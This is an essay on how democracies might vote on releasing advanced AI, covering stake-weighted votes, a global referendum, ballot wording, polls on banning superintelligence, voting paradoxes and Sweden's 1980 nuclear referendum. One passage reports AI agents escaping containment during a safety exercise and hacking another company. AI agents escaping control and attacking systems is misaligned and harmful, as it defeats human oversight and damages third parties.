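In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. They define a stake broadly, as the decision's effect on how well a person's life goes, so feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to have one. People with equal stakes would have equal votes, as in an ordinary election, and those with no stake would have no vote. This is why people in the rest of the country do not vote on where a town puts its playground.

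Suppose a country of 60 people is deciding whether to release an AI system that would also affect a neighbouring country of 40. At home, 40 people would each gain one unit of wellbeing and 20 would each lose one. In the neighbouring country, 15 people would each gain one unit and 25 would each lose four because they would lose their livelihoods. Everyone votes according to their own interests.

| Electorate | For release | Against release |
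|---|---|---|
| Home country, one vote each | 40 | 20 |
| Both countries, one vote each | 55 | 45 |
| Both countries, votes weighted by stake | 55 | 120 |

Adding the neighbours narrows the majority for release, but only weighting the votes reverses it. With weighting, the 25 people who would lose their livelihoods have 100 votes between them, and the 20 opponents at home have another 20.

The weighted result matches the balance of gains and losses. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if people vote according to their interests and their votes are proportional to their stakes, the winner of any contest between two options is the one that does more for people's interests in total. The proof also allows extra weight for people who are badly off. Because the options can always be ranked by that total, weighted majorities cannot produce the voting cycles that worried William Riker.

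One objection is that anyone who knew the stakes well enough to set the weights would already know the right answer. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that officials may know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which outcome those people prefer. That is plausible for a new road but less so for AI, because the size of the stakes is itself in dispute. In the example, release would win if officials valued a lost livelihood at less than 1.4 units instead of four, so officials could decide the vote by setting the weights.

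Weighting could also give more votes to the rich, who have more money to lose. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend proportional weights and accept that wealth might sometimes give people more votes. But they argue that having a lot of money at stake does not necessarily mean having a strong interest. A small group of poor people who stand to lose a place central to their way of life might have more at stake than a billionaire who made a bad investment. By the same reasoning, a clerk facing permanent unemployment should have more votes on AI than a shareholder expecting a slightly smaller fortune.

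Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca suggest giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. This would stop people with many investments from collecting extra votes. However, someone affected by several grave decisions at once would have to split their votes among them. Angell and Huseby prefer to set each person's voting weight separately for each decision.

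Weighting votes by what each voter has at stake would make little difference if the system might kill everyone. Every voter's life would be at stake, so the weights would be fairly similar and the electorate would include the whole world. Weighting would matter far more for a system whose main danger was economic, because the losses could be concentrated among particular workers or countries.

### The Florida Keys votes of 2016

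Two local votes in Florida show how much can depend on where officials draw the boundary. The British biotechnology company Oxitec wanted to test genetically modified male mosquitoes of the species that spreads the Zika virus. The males, which do not bite, would mate with wild females and pass on a gene that kills their offspring, shrinking the local population.

The proposed site was Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people near Key West. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the trial in August 2016, but many residents of the Keys opposed it. According to the O'Neill Institute's *Genetically modified mosquitoes the key to eliminating Zika*, the local mosquito control district responded with two non-binding votes, one in Key Haven and one across Monroe County, which contains the Keys.

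Key Haven's ballot asked about a trial in Key Haven, and ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* reports that the county's question had similar wording. On 8 November, Key Haven voted against the trial by 419 to 224 (65% to 35%). The county voted for a trial by 23,218 to 16,912 (58% to 42%), according to Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*.

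Key Haven had far too few voters to change the county's result. Support across the two counts combined was about 57.5%. For Key Haven's majority to outweigh the county's, each of its ballots would have had to count more than 32 times as much as a ballot from elsewhere. Someone who thought that nearly all the risk would fall on people living beside the release site might consider that weight reasonable, but someone who thought the main danger was Zika spreading through the Keys would not.

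The Cayman Compass reported that most members of the mosquito control board had said they would respect the will of the voters. They did not say which voters. The board's chairman, Phil Goodman, told KFF Health News that he thought people in Key Haven had received bad information about the trial's safety, but he expected the board to go ahead at a different site in the county. Oxitec's chief science officer told WLRN (2016) that the company was very pleased with the county result.

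The board then approved a contract with Oxitec by three votes to two, as Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward* reports. Responsibility for approving the mosquitoes later passed to the Environmental Protection Agency, and Oxitec replaced the original strain with a newer one. The agency issued a permit in May 2020, and the board gave its final approval that August without another referendum. Oxitec began releasing mosquitoes on Cudjoe Key, Ramrod Key and Vaca Key in spring 2021, more than four years after the board approved the contract.

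Key Haven therefore got something close to a veto over its own territory, and the county majority still got its trial. This was a sensible compromise, although residents of the new sites had voted only as part of the county, and before Oxitec changed the strain. It worked because the company could move the trial. Companies can also move a data centre when a town votes against it, but they could not keep the worldwide effects of a superintelligence away from countries that had voted no.

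### The arithmetic of a world vote

If everyone at risk should have a say, a decision on superintelligence would need a worldwide vote. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, puts the world's population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026. About 2.4 billion are under 18, which leaves roughly 5.9 billion adults. If all of them voted and 51% chose to build superintelligence, the roughly 3 billion yes votes would represent only 36% of the world's population.

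India has 1.477 billion people, according to United Nations Population Fund figures in Jagran's Hindi-language newspaper report *युवा शक्ति के शिखर पर भारत*. China had about 1.4 billion in 2024, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*. If each country's share of the votes matched its share of the world's population, India would have nearly 18% and China about 17%. If Indians and Chinese all voted the same way, their side would need fewer than one in four of the remaining votes to win. The United States, with about 350 million people, would have about 4% of the votes on systems that American companies might build.

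Many people could not vote freely. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research body that rates political systems, estimated that 72% of the world's population lived in autocracies at the end of 2024. Most of them live in countries whose governments hold multiparty elections but tilt them in their own favour. Roughly a quarter of the world's people, including everyone in mainland China, live under governments that allow no real choice between rival parties.

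An organiser would have to decide whether to count these people's ballots. If it did, and their governments delivered a quarter of the world's votes to one side, the other side would need more than two thirds of the rest to win. Excluding these people would deny about two billion of them a vote on a system that would affect them as much as anyone else, because they have no vote at home. An organiser could insist on secret ballots and foreign observers, but their governments would have to let the observers in.

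### A double majority of people and states

Another way to limit the power of large countries is to require a double majority, under which a proposal needs the support of most voters and most states. Switzerland uses this rule for constitutional amendments, with cantons in place of states. In November 2020, 50.7% of Swiss voters supported an initiative to make companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage abroad, but it failed because most cantons rejected it.

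If a proposal needed a majority of voters worldwide and a majority in most of the United Nations' 193 member states, it would have to win in at least 97 of them. The 97 least populous members together contain less than 5% of the world's people. Voters in those countries could block a proposal that almost everyone else supported, though they could not pass one without also winning the worldwide count. Under one person, one vote, they would have very little influence.

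A double majority requirement favours whatever happens if the proposal fails. Requiring a double majority to release superintelligence would protect countries that did not want to take the risk, but requiring one to ban it could let a small part of the world's population keep development legal. The earlier comparison between approving and forbidding gives a reason to require a double majority for release but not for a ban. Even then, it would not protect dissenters in a country that voted yes.

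States could also send delegates with different numbers of votes. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, ask which weights would give every individual equal influence on the outcome. If people's preferences are independent of where they live, each delegate's votes should be proportional to the square root of their country's population. India, with more than four times the population of the United States, would then have about twice as many votes. If opinion divides along national lines, it soon becomes fairer to make votes proportional to population. Such divisions seem likely on AI, because people in the same country depend on the same industries and hear the same politicians.

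### Children

The 2.4 billion people under 18 have a great deal at stake, since they would live with the result longest. Brighouse and Fleurbaey nevertheless defend a minimum voting age. Age is an imperfect measure of competence, but most children develop at a similar pace, and a minimum age stigmatises no one because it applies to everyone when they are young. They argue that children's share of power should go to trustees who will look after the children's interests.

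Parents could act as trustees and vote on their children's behalf. The demographer Paul Demeny suggested this in 1986, and members of the German parliament proposed versions of it in 2003 and 2008 without success. In a world vote, these proxy votes would make up about 29% of all ballots.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey oppose extra votes for parents. They accept that parents usually know what their own child needs in the short term, but doubt that parents judge children's long-term political interests better than other adults do. They would rely on the electorate as a whole to represent children. The electorate may do this poorly in a vote on AI if older voters have the most to gain from an early release and the least to lose from a disaster. But extra votes for parents might not correct that, since a parent might be unusually afraid of a catastrophe or unusually desperate for a cure for a sick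 child. In either case, the extra vote would record the parent's judgement and would not show that the child had accepted the risk.

Lowering the voting age would give at least some young people a say of their own. More than 100,000 people aged 16 and 17 registered to vote in Scotland's independence referendum, which also concerned the long term.

### People not yet born

Living people can speak for future people, who cannot vote. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2017. Groups of three chose between an option that paid them more and one that left more money for later groups. The more generous option was chosen by 28% of groups when no one represented the later groups, and by 60% when the researchers asked one member to speak for them. Saijo's team also worked with residents of the Japanese town of Yahaba, some of whom discussed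 local policy as if they were living in 2060.

The experiment suggests that a designated spokesperson can change the outcome of a small discussion. In a referendum, spokespeople could take part in official debates or help draft the information given to voters, but they would have much less influence over millions of people they never met. The participants were also giving up small sums of money, which is easier than giving up a possible cure.

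In Bowman's collection, Arrhenius imagines a more radical vote, in which every possible future person is represented by a guardian angel. Each angel votes for whatever is best for that person, with a weight equal to the person's stake. If existing can be better for someone than never existing, the weighted vote favours whichever option produces the greatest total wellbeing. An enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living could then outvote a smaller, very happy population and everyone alive today. Arrhenius recognises that some readers will take this as proof that the idea is absurd.

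In a vote on superintelligence, the angels could support either side. They would oppose a launch that might cause extinction, because the people they represent would then never exist. But they would also oppose a permanent ban if a successful launch would allow humanity to support far more people. If nobody can be better off for having come into existence, however, people who would exist under only one of the options have nothing at stake, and the living would mostly decide for themselves.

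Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* that we cannot affect people who will live several generations from now, so the all-affected principle does not require us to include them. A common argument for this view is that a major policy changes who meets and has children together. Later generations would therefore consist of different people under each policy, and none of them could complain that another policy would have given them a better life. Even if this is right, it removes only their claim to a vote, and voters can still think it would be terrible for humanity to end.

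### AI systems as voters

A vote about AI also raises the question of whether AI systems could ever be part of the electorate. In the same collection, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg argue that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle automatically excludes them. Members of a democratic body need not always be human, since associations can have cities or companies as members. An entity's origin may not matter much either.

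Beckman and Rosenberg set two further conditions. A voter must be an agent, which might mean having legal status, being able to comply with the law or being able to recognise legitimate authority. A voter must also be a patient, in the philosophical sense of an entity capable of sentience or consciousness. Beckman and Rosenberg doubt that AI systems will ever meet both conditions. The first now seems closer to being met than the second, because some systems can already follow complex written rules, but following rules does not show that a system can feel anything.

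Even a conscious system would be hard to include as a voter. Its developer could run millions of copies, and if each copy had a vote, a company with enough computers could create its own majority. In training the system, the developer could also have shaped its opinion of the release on the ballot. If there were good evidence that a system was conscious, it would be safer to begin with a trustee, independent of the developer, who could argue for the system's interests during the campaign without voting on its behalf.

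## The wording of the question and the choice of options

Even if everyone accepts who may vote, a badly written question can produce a misleading result. Whoever drafts a referendum on AI chooses its wording, including how it defines terms such as "superintelligence", and which policies voters can compare. Either choice can affect the result even when voters' opinions stay the same.

### How much ballot wording matters

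In November 2016, Pennsylvania voted on raising the retirement age of state judges from 70 to 75. The ballot mentioned the new age but not the existing one, so a hurried voter could have thought judges had no age limit. Yost, in *Ballot Initiatives*, describes an experiment from that September in which pollsters randomly gave registered voters one of three versions of the question. The November wording drew 64% support, an earlier official version drew 45%, and a version the pollsters wrote in everyday language drew 37%. Yost thinks the results differed mainly because the November wording left out the current age.

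The measure passed by only 51% to 49%. By then, many voters had probably learned what the proposal would do from a court case about its wording and the news coverage of that case. The political scientists Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan found a similar limit in a survey experiment with about 6,100 Americans, published in 2015, which tested different official descriptions of ballot measures on same-sex marriage and public funding for abortion. The description changed how people said they would vote, even on these familiar subjects, but the effect shrank greatly when respondents also saw which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side. In a smaller follow-up, only 6% of respondents clicked on a link to the full text of the measure.

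A referendum on superintelligence would attract far more publicity than one on the retirement age of judges, so its wording would probably matter less than these experiments suggest. But endorsements help voters only if they know what to infer from them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* points out that Sanders and Steve Bannon have joined in opposing data centres. A voter who usually follows one political side might therefore learn little from the names on a campaign leaflet about AI.

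Some countries have an independent body check the question before the vote. In Britain, the Electoral Commission tests proposed wordings on members of the public. For the 2014 independence referendum, the Scottish government wanted to ask, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Commission found that "Do you agree" nudged people towards yes, and the government accepted the plainer "Should Scotland be an independent country?"

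For the 2016 referendum, the British government proposed asking whether the United Kingdom should remain a member of the European Union, with yes and no as the answers. Some people thought this favoured remaining, because the question did not mention leaving. The Electoral Commission recommended naming both outcomes in the question and in the answers, and the government agreed. In earlier tests, the Commission had found that some people did not know Britain was already a member. In a referendum on AI, many Americans may likewise not know that no federal law requires a company to get approval before it builds a superintelligence.

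Tests like these can reveal that people misunderstand a question or consider it unfair, but not how many votes another wording would have changed, since a country votes on only one version.

### Polls on stopping superintelligence

Pollsters have worded questions about halting advanced AI in several ways. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), they asked likely voters whether they agreed that "superintelligence should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" on its safety, with strong public support. The question did not define superintelligence.

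The survey that the institute had published alongside its Statement, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), was more thorough. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", rated arguments for and against it, and chose a position on its development, from never developing it to developing it as quickly as possible. In September 2026 the same public affairs firm asked about companies building superintelligent AI. According to Mousicos, the firm defined this as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion.

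The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) contains a series of choices between two policies. The ban in these questions would make it illegal "for the time being" to build "AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence", until research had proved them safe. Common Dreams reported that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked voters about Sanders and Casar's plan to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) summarises a YouGov survey conducted in Britain for the group, which campaigns for controls on superintelligence.

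| Poll | Sample | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 UK adults | Prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% support |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Choose when, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once it is safe and controllable |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | 69% agree, 9% disagree, 24% not sure |
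| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Ban more powerful systems, or have no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Ban more powerful systems, or require guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely US voters | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
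| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

Apart from the choice between a ban and guardrails, all these polls put support for stopping or delaying more advanced AI between 58% and 69%. It is hard to say how much of that 11-point range comes from wording, because the polls also differ in country, date and type of respondent, and two have margins of error above four points. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that survey results on AI depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. In ControlAI's poll, 60% of the sample supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, but 73% of the same sample supported halting the "quick development" of superintelligence, which someone who only wanted slower progress could also endorse.

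The alternative offered made a much larger difference. The AI Policy Institute asked the same people to compare the ban with no regulation and with guardrails, and support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was guardrails. The institute's report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows a smaller drop for local data centres. Support for banning them was 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI-specific rules and 38% when it was data centres with guardrails, although both questions worded the ban identically.

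In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. A campaigner could cite that figure as evidence that four in five voters want a ban, while an AI company could cite the guardrails question, in which only 21% chose one. The 82% is probably inflated, because some people agree with almost any reasonable statement when pollsters mention no alternative. But the 21% may be too low, because the guardrails option included a requirement to prevent AI from "evading human control". People who believe such rules would work have little reason to want a ban, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether they would.

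The results on permanent bans also seem to conflict. In 2025, only 30% of respondents said that superhuman AI should never be developed, but 68% supported Sanders and Casar's proposal a year later. Opinion may have hardened, but a simpler explanation is that the 2025 survey let people choose to wait until the technology was safe, and 34% did. If most people with that view answered "yes" to the proposal in 2026 because "no" was further from what they wanted, the two polls largely agree. News reports on the 2025 survey could be misleading for the same reason. The Future of Life Institute emphasised the combined 64%, while Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* put the 30% under its headline.

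People can also support policies that a ballot would present as rivals. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, so at least 37% supported both. Those views are consistent if they want regulation to follow a pause, but a single-choice ballot would force them to give up one of the two.

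Many Americans may want slower AI development, which a vote on a ban would not offer. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports concern about the pace of AI, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A supporter of slower development could reasonably vote either way on a ban. The polls are good evidence that few Americans want AI companies left unregulated, but much weaker evidence that a majority would choose a ban over strict rules.

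### Which systems a ban would cover

Voters also need to know what they are banning. In the Future of Life Institute's February poll, 24% were unsure about prohibiting superintelligence, while 14% were unsure about requiring powerful systems to have a way for operators to shut them down promptly. Part of the difference may be because some respondents were unfamiliar with the word "superintelligence".

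Sanders and Casar's bill has the broadest definition, covering any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across many tasks. If human performance means that of an average adult, general-purpose chatbots already on the market would probably qualify, since they can program, translate and answer legal questions at least as well as most people. Fewer systems would qualify if it means that of the best specialist in each field.

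The bill might cover the newest models under either reading. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If Brockman is right, the bill would apparently prohibit Astra.

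The bill also counts systems that are easy to modify to that level, so it could cover a weaker model that becomes much more capable once a programmer connects it to other software. Mistakes would have serious consequences, because the bill provides for prison sentences of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty," and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems.

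When he announced the bill, Sanders described superintelligence more narrowly, as a mind "smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control. No released system clearly fits that description. If the bill went to a referendum, supporters would probably campaign on Sanders's description, but courts would apply the bill's definition.

In the 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette asked separately about "expert-level AI", which it described as performing "as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks". That is close to the bill's definition of superintelligence, but only 17% of respondents said expert-level AI should never be developed, compared with 30% for superhuman AI. Including people who would wait until the technology was safe, the figures were 57% and 64%. Some voters who support a ban on superintelligence would therefore probably not support a ban on everything the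 bill defines as superintelligence.

The Statement on Superintelligence has the opposite weakness. Its threshold is too high to cover any model now on sale, and it might also exclude a dangerous one. A system that could break into any computer network and outwit any general would not meet the definition if it were mediocre at several other kinds of thinking.

Sanders and Casar's bill partly deals with this through a separate criterion about disempowering humanity, which is closer to what opponents of superintelligence fear but hard to test. Axios recounts an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because an agency could not safely test whether the underlying model could overthrow a government, it would have to decide whether behaviour like this was a sign that it could.

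Another approach is to measure inputs instead of abilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can check such a number before training, and a court can verify it afterwards. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a limit that voters approved one year might be too loose a few years later.

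The AI Policy Institute's ban avoids defining superintelligence by covering everything more powerful than existing systems. It would allow today's products but forbid even a slightly better medical chatbot, and somebody would still have to decide what "more powerful" means. No definition short enough for a ballot paper seems likely to settle such cases. Voters could leave them to a regulator, but their votes would then depend partly on whether they trusted that regulator.

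### The power to choose the proposal

The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much power belongs to the agenda-setter, the person or body that decides which proposal goes to the vote. In their model, voters can either accept the proposal or reject it and get a known fallback.

Suppose AI policy can range from 0, a complete ban, to 100, release without restrictions. Each voter has a preferred point on this scale and votes for whichever of the two policies on the ballot is closer to it. The median voter, who has half the electorate on either side, prefers 40, which might mean release under strict licences.

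If the fallback is 0, a complete ban, the median voter, who prefers 40, will accept any policy between 0 and 80 because it is closer to 40 than the ban is. A setter who wants unrestricted release can therefore pass a policy just under 80, which is almost twice as permissive as the median voter wants. The halfway point between that policy and the ban is just under 40, so everyone who prefers 40 or more votes yes, as do a few people just below 40.

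If the fallback is 60, the median voter is 20 points away from it, so the setter can pass only policies between 20 and 60. A setter who wants unrestricted release can gain nothing from a vote and would prefer not to hold one. If the fallback is 100, even a complete ban would pass, because the ban, at 0, is 40 points from the median voter and the fallback is 60 points away.

The AI Policy Institute's results fit this pattern. Voters preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, and guardrails to a ban by 66% to 21%. An opponent of AI writing the ballot would therefore offer only a ban or no regulation. An AI company would do best to propose weak guardrails when the fallback was a ban.

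Forbidding deployment until voters approve it protects them from an irreversible step taken without their consent, but it also strengthens the position of whoever writes the first proposal to lift the ban. Voters impatient for new medicines might accept far looser rules than they would have chosen freely.

Romer and Rosenthal later tested the model on school budgets in Oregon, where some districts could not keep their schools open if voters rejected the school board's proposal. Those boards obtained more money than the model predicts they would have if they had proposed what the median voter wanted. The evidence is useful because the fallback was written into law and everyone knew what it was. In a vote on AI, the legal fallback might be a ban, but in practice foreign rivals might release similar systems anyway.

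The setter also has less power if voters can expect a better offer later. A voter who prefers 40 might reject 80 if another vote, on a proposal of 50, were likely within a year. Switzerland weakens the setter by letting parliament put a counter-proposal on the ballot beside a citizens' initiative. Voters can approve both and state which they prefer if both pass. Parliament could therefore respond to an initiative for a complete ban on advanced AI by proposing a licensing scheme, and supporters of licensing would not have to choose between a ban and the existing law.

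### Majorities that contradict one another

Adding options reduces the setter's power, but it allows a different problem. Suppose 100 voters rank a ban, licensing and free release as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Ban | Licensing | Free release |
| 33 | Licensing | Free release | Ban |
| 32 | Free release | Ban | Licensing |

The 32 voters in the last row fear that licensing would leave the technology to a few large companies, so they would rather everybody had it or nobody did. The ban beats licensing by 67 to 33, licensing beats free release by 68 to 32, and free release beats the ban by 65 to 35, so each option loses to another by a wide margin.

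If officials put two of the options to a vote and then put the winner against the third, whichever option they saved for the second vote would win. For example, starting with licensing against free release would lead to a ban, while starting with a ban against licensing would lead to free release. The order of the votes would determine the policy even if every voter were honest and well informed.

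William Riker used cases like this to argue against the idea of a popular will, but there is little sign of such a cycle in American opinion on AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8% and also beat the ban, which beat no regulation, so the majorities rank the three options in a consistent order. The cycle above requires many people who like free release best and licensing least, but only 8% of respondents preferred no regulation to guardrails. Cycles are impossible if everyone places the options on the same scale from strict to permissive and prefers policies closer to their own position on it. They become more plausible if the debate is also about who owns AI, because voters may then have reasons to dislike the middle option most.

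### Agreeing on the reasons but not the conclusion

Majorities can conflict even when the only decision is whether to release one system. Suppose voters agree that it should be released only if it is safe enough and its benefits will be widely shared. One third believe both conditions are met. Another third believe the system is safe but expect its owner to keep most of the gains. The remaining third expect the gains to be shared but do not think the system is safe. Two thirds therefore believe the system is safe and two thirds expect the gains to be shared, but only one third believe it should be released.

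Two thirds of voters therefore consider the system safe enough, and two thirds expect its benefits to be shared. But only one third accept both claims, so a direct vote on release would fail by two to one. If people instead voted on each claim separately, and the law permitted release when both received a majority, the system would be released even though two thirds of voters oppose it.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this paradox in courts with several judges. A majority may find that a contract existed and a majority may find that the defendant broke it, even though most of the judges would rule for the defendant. More conditions make the problem worse. If voters also had to judge whether society was ready for the system, and each voter accepted exactly two of the three claims, every claim could win two-thirds support even though no voter accepted all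 three.

Voting on the separate claims has the advantage of letting voters show their reasons. A developer who lost because voters expected the benefits to go to shareholders would know what to change, which it could not learn from a simple no. Courts have a further reason to vote on each issue, since they are supposed to reason consistently from one case to the next. In a referendum on a dangerous system, however, it seems more important that a majority should not have to bear a risk it has rejected. The binding question should therefore be whether to release the system, and officials could survey voters about their reasons.

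### Linked questions on one ballot

A similar difficulty arises when voters decide several connected policies separately. In *The Paradox of Multiple Elections* (1998), Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker showed that the winning combination of results can be the one that the fewest voters chose, or even one that nobody chose. They examined about 1.8 million Los Angeles County ballots from November 1990, when Californians voted on 28 propositions, and found none that matched the winning side on all 28.

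That is not alarming in itself, because there were more than 268 million ways to fill in the ballot and a voter's opinion on one proposition was often unrelated to their opinion on the next. The harm comes when a voter's opinion on one question depends on the answer to another.

Suppose a country holds two votes on the same day, one on whether to release a powerful system and one on whether to create an expensive inspectorate that could withdraw it. Of 100 voters, 35 want the release with the inspectorate, 33 want neither and 32 want the release without the inspectorate. Each voter answers both questions in line with their preferred combination. The release passes by 67 to 33 and the inspectorate fails by 65 to 35, so the country releases the system without inspections.

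The 35 voters who wanted both preferred no release to an uninspected one. The 33 who wanted neither voted against the inspectorate because they hoped there would be nothing to inspect, but they would want inspections if the release went ahead. So 68 of the 100 voters consider an uninspected release, the outcome they get, the worst of the three.

The simplest solution is to hold the votes one after the other. Once people know that the release has passed, the inspectorate wins by 68 to 32. Another solution is to combine the release and the inspectorate in one proposal, but this gives power back to the agenda-setter, who can attach an unpopular measure to a popular one. Combining measures also makes the result harder to interpret. The 68% who supported Sanders and Casar's proposal in the Data for Progress poll were judging a temporary pause and a permanent ban together, and some of them may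 have wanted only the pause.

Many American states limit such bundling by requiring each initiative to deal with a single subject. The rule would not have prevented the bad result in the example, because a release and its inspection are one subject, but it would at least allow drafters to combine them.

### Sweden's nuclear referendum of 1980

Sweden's vote on nuclear power shows how several of these problems can occur together. In the 1970s the country was building one of the world's largest nuclear programmes relative to its population. The Centre Party opposed it, the Moderates and most Social Democrats supported it, and the dispute brought down a coalition government in 1978. After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the Social Democratic leader Olof Palme dropped his opposition to a referendum, which helped keep the issue out of the general election that September.

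The advisory vote took place on 23 March 1980. Six reactors were running and six more were finished or under construction. The parties negotiated three options, which Swedes called "lines":

- Line 1, supported by the Moderates, would phase out nuclear power at a pace that protected jobs and welfare. Sweden would use at most the 12 reactors already running, finished or under construction.
- Line 2, supported by the Social Democrats and the Liberals, had the same text on the front of the ballot paper. On the back, it added energy saving and public ownership of nuclear plants and other large power stations.
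- Line 3, supported by the Centre Party and the Communists, would stop the expansion and close the six running reactors within ten years.

Swedish voters had no option to keep nuclear power permanently or to build more than 12 reactors. Even the option most favourable to nuclear power was labelled a phase-out, although it allowed the number of working reactors to double first.

Turnout was about 76%. Line 2 received 39.1% of the votes, Line 3 received 38.7% and Line 1 received 18.9%, while 3.3% of voters cast blank ballots. Line 2 came first by roughly 22,000 votes out of nearly 4.8 million, but no line had a majority.

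Politicians could defend several interpretations of this result. Almost 97% of voters had chosen some form of phase-out, but the only alternative was a blank ballot. The 58% who supported Line 1 or Line 2 had accepted 12 reactors, which is probably the clearest finding. Line 2 might have beaten either rival in a head-to-head vote. Most Line 1 voters would presumably have preferred Line 2 to a rapid closure, and many on the left who voted for Line 3 would have preferred Line 2 to Line 1. Nobody can be sure, because the ballot did not record second choices.

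That June, parliament decided that Sweden would complete the 12 reactors and close the last of them by 2010, a date that had not been on the ballot. Legislators based the date on an expected working life of 25 years for each reactor, and the last two started up in 1985. Nuclear power soon supplied nearly half of Sweden's electricity.

Later parliaments repeatedly changed the plan. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they scheduled two early closures for the mid-1990s, then cancelled them in 1991. A 1997 agreement between parties abandoned the 2010 deadline but closed the two reactors at Barsebäck, one in 1999 and the other in 2005. Ten reactors were still running in 2010, when the last was supposed to close, and that June parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace them with new ones at the same sites.

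The owners closed four more reactors between 2015 and 2020, mainly because they were losing money. That left six, the same number as on the day of the referendum. Without holding another referendum, parliament then removed the limit of ten reactors and the restriction to existing sites, with effect from the start of 2024, and in May 2025 it approved state loans and price guarantees for companies that build new reactors.

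None of these parliaments clearly defied the voters. The winning option promised to phase out nuclear power at whatever pace employment and welfare allowed, so a government could always argue that they did not yet allow it. And no one could expect voters in 1980 to bind Swedes who were not yet born. But the vote did not settle the dispute, partly because the parties had written options that avoided the choice between keeping nuclear power and giving it up.

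A referendum on superintelligence could easily offer voters only different kinds of ban, such as a permanent ban, a ban until scientists agree it is safe, and a ban until a regulator is ready. A large majority would then have voted for a ban, but supporters of development would have had no option to choose. The government could also decide for itself when scientists agreed. A better ballot would include the existing law as an option, name the body that decides whether the conditions for lifting a ban have been met, and give a date by which voters would be asked again.

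## Majorities, turnout rules and strength of preference

A ballot with a clear question and a fair set of options still needs a rule for deciding how many votes are enough. Most referendums use simple majority, under which the option with more votes wins. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

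- It always gives a result, even if the result is a tie.
- It treats voters alike, so only the number of votes matters and not who cast them.
- It treats the options alike, so neither needs more votes than the other.
- It responds to every change of mind. If the options are tied, one voter moving towards an option makes it win, and an option that is winning never loses because it gained support.

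The proof starts with 100 people who split 50 to 50 between releasing an AI system and forbidding it. If the rule declared release the winner, swapping the two options on every ballot would make the ban the winner. But the count would still be 50 to 50, so the result must be a tie. If one voter then switches to release, release wins, and further switches to release cannot undo the win. Release therefore wins with any majority, and by the same reasoning so does the ban.

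May's theorem implies that anyone who proposes a rule other than majority rule for choosing between two options has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions, and should be able to explain why. The theorem does not show that majorities decide wisely, and it does not cover ballots with three or more options.

### Supermajorities for deployment

A supermajority requirement deliberately treats the options differently. If release needed 60% of the vote, 59 supporters would lose to 41 opponents. Requiring two thirds is equivalent to counting each vote against release twice, and requiring three quarters is equivalent to counting it three times.

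One reason to favour refusal in this way is that voters may be unable to reverse a mistaken release. A supermajority also protects against brief swings in opinion. Suppose average support for release is 48%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points between votes. Under simple majority, each vote has about a 25% chance of approving the release, and the chance that at least one of ten independent votes approves it is about 94%. With a 60% threshold, that chance falls to roughly one in 3,000. Losing voters may also find a large majority easier to accept, as Arnesen's Norwegian respondents did.

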